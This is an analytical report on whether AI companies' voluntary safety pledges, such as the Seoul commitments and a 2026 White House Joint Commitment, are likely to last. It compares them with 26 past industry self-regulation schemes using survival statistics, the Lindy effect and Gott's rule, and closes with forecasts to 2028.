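Some companies have proposed arrangements that fall between a pledge and a law. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. By September, according to Rubio-Licht, leaders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, and Elon Musk suggested that competitors, including Chinese ones, test each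 other's models.

FINRA is an ambitious comparison because it isn't really voluntary. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, the SEC oversees it, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. An AI body that companies could leave would have none of that power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. They would also need agreed measurements, a way to tell others when a model fails, and a rule requiring the company to fix the failure.

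A joint body could also expose the companies to antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

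To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Executives who call for the same policy in public haven't necessarily agreed on anything, so the case looks difficult on that ground alone. An actual agreement would be more vulnerable to an antitrust claim. If the companies jointly limited training and punished any company that broke the limit, the arrangement would start to resemble the broadcasters' Television Code, which collapsed after an antitrust case. Sharing test methods is easier to defend because it doesn't have to reduce what customers can buy.

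Ee and O'Brien thought in 2023 that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease such fears. But a president's endorsement doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law, and the signatories of the 2026 agreement have promised to keep meeting about standards. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, but a binding joint slowdown would be much safer legally if a law authorized it.

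### Coding the three pledges

The White House commitments count as dormant because nobody has monitored or enforced them as a joint pledge since the administration that secured them left office. The companies still do much of what they promised, such as red-teaming, so someone who gave more weight to those practices could reasonably code the commitments as still running.

The Seoul pledge weakened in February 2025, when several signatories missed the deadline for its central duty. This dating follows the precedent of the distillers' advertising ban, which counts as weakened from the time one company openly broke it. The Seoul pledge would not count as weakened under a stricter rule that considered only changes to the text.

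| Commitment | Start | First material weakening | End | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | None clearly identified | None | Dormant; laws in California and the EU cover some duties | Wang and colleagues |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | February 2025, when several companies published no framework | None | Still running; partly converted into law in California and the EU | British government; Wildeford |
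| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | None identified | None | Still running, after just over two months | Mascellino; Duball |

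## How often commitments weaken, end or become law

The AI companies' joint pledges are all less than four years old, too recent to show how they will end. The 26 older commitments in chemicals, advertising, finance, internet platforms and biotechnology are more informative because 19 of them have ended. The estimates below are original calculations from those 26 hand-picked cases, not published findings.

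| Outcome by December 2026 | Cases | Share | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still running | 7 | 27% | Responsible Care, advertising complaint body, children's food advertising initiative, Equator Principles, DNA order screening, 14-day embryo limit, restraint on heritable gene editing |
| Abandoned | 7 | 27% | Nanoscale programme, spirits advertising ban, Television Code, Net-Zero Banking Alliance, SEC supervision of investment banks, Do Not Track, Meta's US fact-checking |
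| Converted into law, wholly or partly | 7 | 27% | Takeover code, Libor, cigarette code, data sellers' principles, Network Advertising Initiative's code, EU hate speech code, EU disinformation code |
| Fulfilled, wholly or partly | 5 | 19% | 33/50, PFOA programme, High Production Volume Challenge, recombinant DNA pause, H5N1 pause |

Seven commitments became law, and seven disappeared with nothing in their place. Only the takeover code and Libor were converted completely. In the other five conversions, the law took over part of the duty or covered only some of the people the commitment had protected. A stricter definition could count those five as abandoned, which would raise the abandonment rate from 27 to 46 percent. Counting the SEC's programme as a conversion would lower it to 23 percent. Roughly a quarter to a half of the commitments were therefore abandoned, depending on how these cases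 are classified.

None of the 26 is dormant, probably because people rarely think to list a scheme that has gone quiet.

### How long they lasted

Each commitment's lifetime runs from its start until it was abandoned, became law or succeeded. The seven commitments still running are censored at their present age. The youngest, the restraint on heritable gene editing, is about 11 years old, so no case is censored in the first ten years. Over that period, the product-limit formula gives the same answer as simple counting.

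| Age in years | Commitments that ended since the previous row | Calculation | Still in force | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recombinant DNA pause, H5N1 pause, nanoscale programme | 23/26 | 88% | 71–96% |
| 5 | Data sellers' principles, SEC supervision, Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 33/50 | 23/26 × 19/23 | 73% | 54–86% |
| 10 | Cigarette code, disinformation code, High Production Volume Challenge, Do Not Track, Meta's fact-checking, hate speech code, PFOA programme | 23/26 × 19/23 × 12/19 | 46% | 29–65% |
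| 20 | None | No change | 46% | 29–65% |

The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard way to account for chance in a small sample. They don't account for bias in how the sample was chosen, which could easily cause a larger error than chance.

At ten years, 12 of the 26 commitments (46 percent) were in force, five had been fulfilled at least in part, four had become law and five had been abandoned. More than half had therefore ended, but only about one in five had been abandoned. A few dates fall close to a cut-off. The PFOA programme, for example, closed at the end of 2015, just short of ten years after its launch, and counting it as a ten-year survivor would raise the share in force to 50 percent.

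The 20-year figure is much less reliable. Two ongoing cases, gene editing and DNA screening, are less than 20 years old, so they drop out of the calculation before that point. Two others began in 2006 and are only now reaching it. The remaining eight have records clearly longer than 20 years, and all of them lasted through their second decade.

A commitment can still give way to law after ten years. Of the RSPB's ten schemes that did, four were 11 to 15 years old at the time. The sample of 26 happens to contain no such case.

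### How long before they weakened

The second estimate measures how long each commitment lasted until its first material weakening, or until it ended without one. It shows the share of commitments still in force with their central duty intact.

| Age in years | Commitments that weakened or ended since the previous row | Intact | Share | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both research pauses, nanoscale programme, Do Not Track, Network Advertising Initiative's code | 21 of 26 | 81% | 62–92% |
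| 5 | Data sellers' principles, SEC supervision, Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 33/50, gene editing | 16 of 26 | 62% | 43–78% |
| 10 | Cigarette code, disinformation code, High Production Volume Challenge, Meta's fact-checking, hate speech code, PFOA programme | 10 of 26 | 38% | 22–57% |
| 20 | 14-day embryo limit | 9 of 26 | 35% | 19–54% |

The dates of first weakening are less certain than the end dates. The Network Advertising Initiative let companies join without following its code at some point in 2002, which could be just before or just after the two-year mark. Five commitments, including Responsible Care and the cigarette code, have no clearly identifiable first weakening, but they may have weakened early without anyone recording it. If all five had weakened within five years, the five-year figure would fall from 62 to 50 percent. The ten-year figure would barely change, because only Responsible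 Care lasted that long.

Counts are a safer way than a curve to describe what happened after commitments weakened. Ten commitments weakened materially at an identifiable date. Two of these, the 14-day limit and the restraint on gene editing, are norms among scientists and are still in force. Of the other eight, six ended within about a year of weakening: the spirits ban, the Television Code, Libor, the banking alliance, the disinformation code and the High Production Volume Challenge. Do Not Track lasted another six years, and the Network Advertising Initiative's code lasted about another 23.

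On this evidence, the first material weakening of a commitment usually comes late and is a bad sign. Hindsight probably exaggerates this pattern, though, because a change is easier to recognise as material once the scheme has collapsed.

### Changing the sample

With so few cases, both estimates depend heavily on which ones are included. The next table repeats them on different samples. The first figure in each cell is the share still in force, and the figure in brackets is the share still in force and intact.

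| Sample | Cases | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 26 | 88% (81%) | 73% (62%) | 46% (38%) | 46% (35%) |
| Without the longest-lived case in each sector | 21 | 86% (81%) | 67% (57%) | 33% (29%) | 33% (29%) |
| Without the two research pauses and the banking alliance | 23 | 96% (87%) | 83% (70%) | 52% (43%) | 52% (39%) |
| Open-ended promises only | 20 | 100% (90%) | 85% (70%) | 60% (50%) | 60% (45%) |
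| Begun in 1990 or later | 18 | 89% (78%) | 67% (50%) | 33% (22%) | 33% (17%) |

The second row leaves out the famous survivors: Responsible Care, the spirits ban, the takeover code, the Network Advertising Initiative's code and the 14-day limit. Without them, the ten-year figure falls from 46 to 33 percent. The third row leaves out cases that make commitments look short-lived for special reasons. Scientists meant their pauses to be brief, and the banking alliance faced an organised political campaign.

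The five-year result is fairly robust, with at least two-thirds of the commitments still in force in every version. The ten-year result varies much more, from a third to three-fifths. In every version, at least half had weakened or ended by then, which is probably the most useful finding here for anyone relying on a promise not backed by law.

The last row suggests that the full sample overstates how long commitments last. Six of the eight commitments that began before 1990 lasted more than ten years, compared with six of the 18 that began later. People probably remember schemes from 1952 or 1968 because they lasted, whereas more recent failures are still on record. It is also possible, but less likely, that industries have become worse at keeping commitments. The last row is therefore a better guide than the first for a commitment made in the 2020s, although it includes programmes with planned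 end dates. Excluding those programmes and the H5N1 pause leaves 13 commitments, of which ten (77 percent) lasted five years and six (46 percent) lasted ten.

### What the longer-lasting commitments had in common

Twenty-six cases are too few to separate the effects of several causes statistically, especially when the causes tend to occur together. But they can show which explanations fit the order of events and which have obvious exceptions.

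The record fits well with the idea that promises weaken as they become more burdensome, because in two cases the burden grew while the promise itself stayed the same. The 14-day limit on growing embryos barely restricted scientists until 2016, when they learned to grow embryos for nearly that long, and their society relaxed it five years later. Advertisers agreed to honour Do Not Track when few people used it, and narrowed their promise within months of Microsoft's plan to switch it on by default. DNA screening is the exception, because companies have kept their protocol for 17 years and mostly added to it, even though checking an order takes up a growing share of its price as DNA gets cheaper.

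Sanctions seem to have helped the takeover code, whose panel could cut an offender off from banks and lawyers, and the advertising complaint body, which can refer a company that ignores it to the FTC. But the distillers' ban outlasted both with no outside auditor and no known penalty. It probably needed neither, because anyone could see if a distiller advertised on television. Outside checks matter more when a breach is easy to hide, as it was with Libor.

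A theoretical model supports a similar conclusion about penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of AI developers racing for a large prize. Each can take precautions or skip them and go faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, developers skip them even though taking them would be better for everyone. In the model, skipping precautions is better for everyone below that range, and developers choose to take them above it.

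In the model, developers may promise each other to work safely, and only those that promise and then cheat are penalised. This produced more safe behaviour in the conflict range than punishment alone, and it avoided punishing useful risk-taking by developers who had promised nothing. The penalty, which slows the cheat down, is an assumption of the model, and no AI company has agreed to let a competitor or an outside body slow it down in this way.

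Commitments that members can easily leave are likely to end sooner. The banking alliance lost 12 large members in two months, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme without needing anyone's agreement. ESG Dive reported that a similar alliance of asset managers suspended its activities in 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left. The Equator Principles are just as easy to leave, but about 130 institutions stayed when four of the biggest American banks left in 2024.

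A fixed end date limits how long a commitment lasts but makes companies more likely to keep it. Of the six commitments with an end date, all but the nanoscale programme reached it with their aims at least partly met. The PFOA programme and 33/50 both hit their targets.

A programme can meet its overall target even when many companies miss their own pledges. In its final record of 33/50, the EPA (1999) compared 779 companies' results with their numerical pledges and found that 186 companies, or 24 percent, had fallen short. Releases from those 186 rose slightly between 1990 and 1995, while releases from the companies that kept their pledges fell by 65 percent. The programme still exceeded its overall target, helped by reductions at companies that had made no pledge. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances*, which reviewed the programme while it was running, non-participants accounted for 26 percent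 of the reductions so far, and 40 percent of the reductions had come before the programme began.

A procedure for changing the rules may also help a commitment last. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists this as a feature of effective programmes, along with outside pressure and impartial checks. Under Responsible Care, for instance, the American association added a security code after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Celebrating 40 Years of Responsible Care*. But the banking alliance used the same freedom to make its duties optional. Being able to change the rules helps a commitment last, but whether the original promise survives depends on what the members want.

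### Shared reputation and free riding

Economists long expected voluntary schemes like these to collapse. If a programme improves an entire industry's reputation, a company that stays out benefits without having to meet the programme's requirements. If every company reasons this way, nobody joins or the members gradually leave. This free-rider problem makes the survival of Responsible Care hard to explain.

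Barnett and King looked for evidence of this shared reputation in share prices. They measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed people between 1980 and 2000. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in the United States, they lost about 1.1 percent. That was almost as much as the average loss for the company that had the accident, which was about 1.4 percent over the whole period.

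After the programme began, the loss to other companies became negligible. Controlling for the time since Bhopal didn't explain the change, which suggests that investors weren't simply forgetting the disaster. The improvement was specific to accidents at member companies, which alarmed investors less than before. Barnett and King suggest that this was because members had opened their plants to neighbours and coordinated their response to accidents. If so, the programme could protect the industry's reputation without making any plant cleaner, which would reconcile this result with King and Lenox's finding that members did not cut pollution faster.

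Non-members' shares gained just as much protection as members' did. That is exactly the situation in which free riding should destroy a programme.

A company may have reason to stay in a voluntary programme even if it could get most of the benefits without paying. Suppose ten companies each pay $1 million a year to take part, and each one's participation is worth $200,000 to every company in the industry. With all ten in, each company gets $2 million of benefit, for a net gain of $1 million. If one leaves and the other nine stay, it pays nothing and still gets $1.8 million. But if its departure would end the programme, its net gain would fall to zero, so it should stay. Large companies are most likely to face this second outcome, since others notice when they leave.

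Evidence from the chemical industry fits this account. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of data on chemical companies to examine whether they took part to get something that only members received or to keep alive a programme that helped everyone. The data favoured the second explanation.

The same logic can also give members a reason to leave. Once the largest American banks had left the banking alliance, a remaining member could no longer save it by staying but still faced the legal and political risk of membership.

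Shared reputation only restrains behaviour that outsiders can see. Every bank on the Libor panel benefited when people trusted the rate, and the eventual scandal damaged them all. Some still submitted false figures for years, because false figures are much easier to conceal than an explosion and each bank could expect its own to go unnoticed.

### Heading off a law

Another theory is that companies regulate themselves so that the government won't, accepting some cost now to make a stricter law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out an early version in 2000. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows the mechanism in a simple model.

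A company first decides how much to do voluntarily. The regulator then decides how hard to push for a law, knowing that the legislature may refuse. Pushing harder raises the probability of success, p, but costs the regulator time and political capital, γ(p). The regulator stops pushing at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it is expected to gain:

γ′(p) = U(q\*) − U(r)

Here U(q\*) is the value to society of the best possible law, U(r) is the value of what the company already does, and γ′(p) is the cost of raising the probability slightly further. As the company does more, the right-hand side shrinks and the regulator makes less effort.

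Suppose the best law is worth 100, and giving it a probability p of passing takes effort equivalent to 100p² on the same scale. If the company does nothing, the regulator pushes until the law has a 50 percent chance of passing. If the company makes a promise worth 40, the law would add only 60, so the regulator stops at 30 percent. A promise worth less than half as much as the law has cut the company's risk of a strict law by 20 percentage points.

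Society's expected gain in this example, after the regulator's costs, still rises from 25 to 49, because it gets the promise for certain. Fleckinger and Glachant find that society benefits from the early promise when legislation is the regulator's only tool. If the regulator would otherwise have negotiated an agreement with the company, the early promise makes society worse off, because it weakens the threat of law and so lets the company commit to less.

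The model assumes that the company keeps its promise, so it doesn't describe what happens later. But the theory implies that a promise made only to prevent a law should weaken if the law becomes unlikely for some other reason, because the company then has no reason to keep the promise.

The first privacy programmes match this prediction closely. The Network Advertising Initiative shrank to two members after the FTC lost interest and revived when the FTC's interest returned. Gellman and Dixon found a smaller example at the dormant Online Privacy Alliance, whose website appeared to have been updated in 2011, just as Congress and the FTC were returning to the subject. They argued that nobody could judge the revived advertising code until the pressure had faded again, and it has not faded.

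The distillers' ban gives weaker support. The threat of legislation from Congress was greatest in the 1940s and 1950s, and the ban lasted about 40 years after that. The distillers voted to end it six months after a Supreme Court decision made a law against their advertising less likely to survive a court challenge, but Seagram had broken the ban before the vote.

Responsible Care is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment that continued after regulation arrived. It largely failed to prevent regulation, since Congress soon wrote similar duties into the Clean Air Act. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the industry's code had much in common with the part of the Act that requires plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how an accident could happen and write a plan to prevent it. The association later added outside certification and still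 runs the programme, which it would have had little reason to do if its only aim had been to head off such a law. This suggests that reputation was the stronger motive, or at least became so.

It also matters whether a commitment's cost is one-off or recurring. A company that has replaced a toxic solvent doesn't save much by going back to it. According to the EPA, releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell by another 11 percent in the year after the programme ended, while releases of other listed chemicals hardly changed. An international ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, some of which were on the 33/50 list, may explain part of the fall. A promise to keep reviewing orders, paying auditors or turning down customers costs money every year, so it should be more likely to weaken when the pressure eases.

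A receding threat of law explains few of the seven abandoned commitments. It may have contributed to the end of the distillers' ban and perhaps of Do Not Track. The nanoscale programme and the SEC's supervision of investment banks closed after working badly. In the other three cases, government, or a powerful part of it, wanted companies to promise less, whereas in the theory it pushes them to promise more. The Justice Department sued over the Television Code, Republican officials threatened the banks in the climate alliance, and Meta dropped its fact-checkers as a president who had threatened its chief executive returned to office.

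A voluntary commitment can also end when the threatened legislation takes effect. Both EU codes for internet platforms had the threat of legislation behind them from the start, and both came under the Digital Services Act in 2025. The platforms dropped nearly a third of their disinformation measures as that date approached, so the pressure of imminent enforcement can also weaken a commitment.

A threat of law supports a promise only if companies believe that the government can legislate if they break the promise and will hold off if they keep it. Delmas and Terlaak argue that American regulators struggle with both, because Congress, several agencies, the states and the courts can all intervene. When they wrote in 2002, the Netherlands had more than 100 negotiated environmental agreements. The United States had about 40 voluntary agreements of all kinds, none of which explicitly replaced regulation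 for an entire industry.

The 26 cases show a similar divide. All four of the British and EU commitments became law, at least in part. Three American commitments also became law, but only in part. Five of the seven abandoned commitments were purely American, and American companies played a large part in the collapse of the other two. Four European cases are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since the British and EU schemes may be well known because they ended in legislation.

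## Whether past survival predicts future survival, and what follows for AI commitments

Twelve of the 26 past commitments lasted ten years. Eight of those twelve clearly began more than 20 years ago, and all eight lasted at least 20 years. That fits the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we can expect it to continue. If voluntary commitments follow this pattern, we have reason to trust Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks a little more because they have survived for three years.

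### From a delicatessen to a formula

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met at night to talk about show business. In a 1964 article in *The New Republic*, Albert Goldman described their theory that a television comedian has a limited stock of material and uses it up faster by appearing every week. In that theory, past exposure shortens the career that remains, which is nearly the opposite of the modern idea. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, says it isn't clear that Goldman was describing the same principle.

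The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave the idea its modern form in 1982. He wrote that a person who has produced a given amount of work will, on average, go on to produce the same amount again. In 2012 the essayist Nassim Taleb extended this to books, technologies and anything else without a natural limit on its lifespan. By his reasoning, a book that has been in print for 40 years has an expected 40 more years in print, and if it survives another ten, that figure rises to 50. Taleb took long survival as a sign of robustness.

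These claims correspond to a family of curves called power laws. If lifetimes follow a power law with exponent a, the chance that a thing of age t lasts at least a further s is

(t / (t + s))^a

The hazard at age t is then a/t, so it halves every time the age doubles. The exponent makes a large difference.

| Exponent a | Chance of lasting as long again | Median time left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
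| 1/2 | 71% | 3 times the age | Infinite |
| 1 | 50% | Equal to the age | Infinite |
| 2 | 25% | 0.4 times the age | Equal to the age |

Mandelbrot's version, in which the average time left equals the age, needs an exponent of 2. At that exponent, three-quarters of the things that reach a given age never double it, but the few that last much longer raise the average. With an exponent of 1 or less, a few last so long that the average is infinite, and only the median is useful. Ord points out that the average and the median can't both equal the age, so anyone who uses the rule has to choose between them.

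### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at an exponent of 1 without any data on lifetimes. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it had a 50 percent chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. By his account, he told a friend that the Wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. He published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993).

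The same reasoning gives the chance that something will last any given further time. Something of age t will last at least s longer only if the present falls within the first t/(t + s) of its total life. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in that life, the chance of this is t/(t + s).

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge after 2.43 years. On the pledge's first anniversary, in September 2024, Gott's rule would have given it a 1/2.43, or 41 percent, chance of lasting that long. The chance would have been 17 percent with an exponent of 2 and 64 percent with an exponent of 1/2. The outcome was unsurprising under any of these, so we can't use it to determine which exponent is right.

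The second example is the Joint Commitment that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. On 6 December it was 68 days old, or 0.19 years, so Gott's rule gives it a 19 percent chance of reaching its first anniversary. This is far too pessimistic, because a new pledge signed by a president and backed by six of the largest technology companies rarely disappears within months. Everyone knew that on the day of the ceremony, when the rule would have given the pledge no chance of lasting any time.

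In a larger test of his rule, Gott applied it in 1993 to the 313 world leaders then in power. *Space Longevity* reports that 94.55 percent of them left office within the 95 percent range, with one case still undecided. That is a good result, but the range is wide, with the remaining time falling anywhere from one thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times it. For Anthropic's safety framework, now a little over three years old, the range is another month to another 125 years.

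Ord explains why the rule can pass such tests and still be a poor guide. If we estimate at every moment of a thing's life that its remaining life equals its age, the estimate will be too high exactly half of the time. This is true even for human lives, which do not follow the Lindy pattern. But individual errors can be huge. Caves (2000) points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that the rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

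Caves argues that learning a thing's age only rules out shorter lifetimes. The rest of any prediction depends on what we already knew about how long such things last. For a voluntary commitment of age t, the probability of lasting a further time s is the share of comparable pledges that reach age t + s, divided by the share that reach age t. In a later paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), he concludes that Gott's rule should be used only where a phenomenon "has no identifiable time scales". Political promises have many, set by elections, summit deadlines and product cycles.

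### Survivors can look stronger without getting stronger

Suppose companies make 200 pledges on the same day. Half are fragile, and each of these has a 50 percent chance of ending each year. The other half are sturdy, and each has a 5 percent chance. These chances stay the same as the pledges age.

| Age in years | Fragile pledges left | Sturdy pledges left | Chance that a surviving pledge ends within a year |
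|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 28% |
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 21% |
| 3 | 13 | 86 | 11% |
| 5 | 3 | 77 | 7% |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 5% |

An outsider who can't tell the two kinds apart will see the hazard fall from 28 to 5 percent as the fragile pledges drop out, even though no individual pledge has become safer. A pledge's survival is evidence that it was sturdy from the start.

Ord works out the general case. If each thing has a constant hazard, and those hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum K, the share surviving to age t is

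(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is almost exactly 1/(Kt), which is Gott's rule. The pattern still holds if each thing wears out with age, provided its hazard grows no faster than a power of its age. It disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life. It also weakens if every pledge's hazard stays above some minimum. In the table the hazard can never go below 5 percent, so after about ten years, further survival no longer lowers the estimated hazard.

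Old promises may be more likely to last because age strengthens them, for example as staff and auditors build their careers around them, or only because the weak ones have already failed. Keeping a weak pledge alive for long enough would make it strong in the first case but not in the second. Past survival is also less informative when conditions change. If a pledge lasted 20 years under light competition, that doesn't show it would survive heavy competition.

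### Adding evidence from other pledges

The mixture also suggests how to correct Gott's rule. Dorsch, in *The Lindy Effect*, describes a standard model in which the unknown hazard follows a bell-like distribution called a gamma, and each year of survival shifts it downwards. It follows from this model that the chance of lasting a further s is

((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a

Roughly, b is the total number of years that comparable pledges have been in force, and a is the number that ended in that time. Gott's rule is the special case in which a is 1 and b is 0, meaning that we have no experience with comparable pledges.

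In their first ten years, the 26 past commitments ended at a rate of about 7 percent a year, or one ending for every 14 years in force. Setting a to 1 and b to 14 treats this record as fairly weak evidence, since it counts as one ending when there were actually 14. It still raises the Joint Commitment's chance of reaching its first anniversary from 19 to 95 percent. A single year of comparable experience would have raised it to 59 percent. The estimate changes this much because the Joint Commitment's ten weeks of survival provide so little information that almost any relevant evidence outweighs them.

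A cruder estimate is similar. All 20 open-ended promises among the 26 cases lasted at least two years. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord traces to 1814, the chance of a failure after n successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next open-ended promise fails to last two years is therefore 1 in 22, or about 5 percent.

Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because pledges that collapse within months are rarely recorded. They also count a pledge as surviving until it formally ends, though companies may have stopped acting on it long before.

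### Does the hazard fall with age?

The 26 cases allow a direct test of whether past survival predicts future survival. The table shows, for each age, the total years that commitments spent in force and the number that ended. Most dates are accurate to within a few months, which is good enough for this purpose.

| Age | Total years in force | Endings | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 116 | 7 | 6% |
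| 5 to 10 years | 79 | 7 | 9% |
| 10 to 20 years | 108 | 0 | 0% |
| Over 20 years | 141 | 5 | 4% |

The risk that a commitment ends rises slightly during its first ten years and then drops. It averages about 2 percent a year after year ten, compared with 7 percent before. Carpenter and Lewis found a similar pattern for American government agencies, whose risk of termination peaked at about year five.

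Biologists use a graph to test the same question for species. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) plots the share of species still alive against age. If the points form a straight line when the share is on a logarithmic scale, the hazard is constant. If they form a straight line only when age is on a logarithmic scale too, survival follows a power law and the hazard falls with age. Even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, fit the constant hazard. The voluntary commitments also fit it for their first ten years, with a slight downward bend, but their line is flat after that.

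Some of the early endings were planned. Without the four chemical programmes with end dates and the two research pauses, the hazard is 3 percent a year in the first five years, 7 percent from five to ten, and 2 percent afterwards. The hazard therefore rises and falls more sharply among open-ended commitments, which are most like an AI company's framework.

Another way to test Gott's rule is to take the commitments that reached a given age and compare the share that survived to a later age with the share the rule predicts. This test excludes commitments made too recently to have reached the later age.

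| Had lasted | Then reached | Gott's rule | Past commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 40% | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| 5 years | 10 years | 50% | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| 10 years | 20 years | 50% | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| 20 years | 40 years | 50% | 3 of 7 (43%) |

No single exponent fits all four rows. Gott's rule fits commitments older than 20 years fairly well, but with only seven cases that is mostly luck. It badly underestimates how long young commitments survive.

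In the data, commitments end less often after their first ten years, but survivorship bias could have produced much of this drop. The RSPB's schemes also suggest that the lack of any ending between ten and 20 years is partly luck. Among commitments that began in 1990 or later, the rate of ending still drops, from about 9 percent a year to 2 percent. However, the 2 percent figure is based on one ending, that of the Network Advertising Initiative's code, and could be this low by chance even if the true rate were nearly 10 percent.

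There is weak evidence that promises more than ten years old are less likely to fail than younger ones, and no evidence that a three-year-old promise is less likely to fail than a new one. Every AI safety framework is less than ten years old. If anything, open-ended promises seem more likely to fail in their second five years than in their first.

### Where the pattern should fail

When a commitment has a fixed deadline, its age is a misleading guide to how much longer it will last. Caves imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and wakes to find that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives a two in three chance that at least ten more minutes remain, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. Similarly, in 2014 the EPA's PFOA programme was eight years old and, under its public terms, had one year left.

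Age is also a poor guide to whether a promise will last if keeping it hasn't yet required giving anything up. The 14-day embryo limit, for example, weakened only after scientists became able to break it. It would be better to measure a promise's age from the day when keeping it first requires a sacrifice. By that measure, Anthropic's pause pledge had an age of zero when the company dropped it, because the company had never had to pause. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold began to bind only in August 2026.

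If the burden keeps growing, the hazard should grow with it. Ord showed that a slow increase can leave the Lindy pattern intact, while an exponential one destroys it. DNA makers have kept screening as its relative cost slowly rose, but a promise to stay behind a competitor whose models improve every few months could become unsustainable much faster.

After a first defection, a commitment can end much sooner than its age would suggest. The distillers' television ban was 48 years old when Seagram showed its first whisky commercial in March 1996. By Gott's rule, it had a 99 percent chance of lasting another eight months, but it ended within that time. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed ten months after Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, though by the same rule it had an 82 percent chance of lasting longer than that.

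One sensible response to a breach is to count the commitment's age from that point. A month after Seagram's commercial, this would have given the liquor industry's ban on broadcast advertising a one in eight chance of lasting another seven months. But this is only appropriate when the other parties lose by continuing to comply, which they did not in gene editing after He Jiankui's breach.

### Three forecasts to the end of 2028

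The three ranges below are judgements based on the past cases and the AI companies' own short record, adjusted for features of each promise. They apply only if the companies concerned still exist and still develop leading models. The first two apply to any one of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| At the end of 2028 | Gott's rule alone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a published safety framework in some form | 47–61% | 90–97% |
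| Its strongest current duty is still in force and no weaker, if no law has taken it over | 27–59% | 25–45% |
| The Joint Commitment is still active as a voluntary pledge | 8% | 40–60% |

The largest AI developers could hardly abolish their safety frameworks altogether, because California and the EU already require them to have one and New York will from January 2027. Documents also tend to survive under new names. For example, Meta's Frontier AI Framework is now the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which reached version 2.1 in October 2026, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026).

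The main threat is that a federal law could cancel the state requirements without replacing them. Draft bills in both chambers would override state AI laws. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, and the leading House bill would require frameworks. Even if Congress removed the requirement, the EU's would remain.

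If we count only voluntary policies that go beyond the law, the range should be lower, perhaps 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic already keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could retire the policy without changing the framework.

Anthropic's strongest duty is its pair of conditional promises to delay, and OpenAI's is its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. On a strict count, three of the four companies' frameworks weakened materially over about seven and a half years of combined existence, a rate of 40 percent a year. At that rate, a duty has a 44 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2028. If exceptions for competitors' behaviour count as weakening, all four weakened within four and a half combined years, and the chance falls to 16 percent.

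The older cases are more encouraging, since 70 percent of the open-ended promises were intact after five years. The remaining AI duties are also easier to keep than the ones the companies gave up, because several already depend on what competitors do. But they are close to constraining what companies do. OpenAI released its first Critical model in September 2026 and still has to finish an update to its framework. If a company has to hold back a product for several months while a rival releases one, its duty probably has only a 15 to 30 percent chance of surviving. If that never happens, the chance could be 45 to 65 percent.

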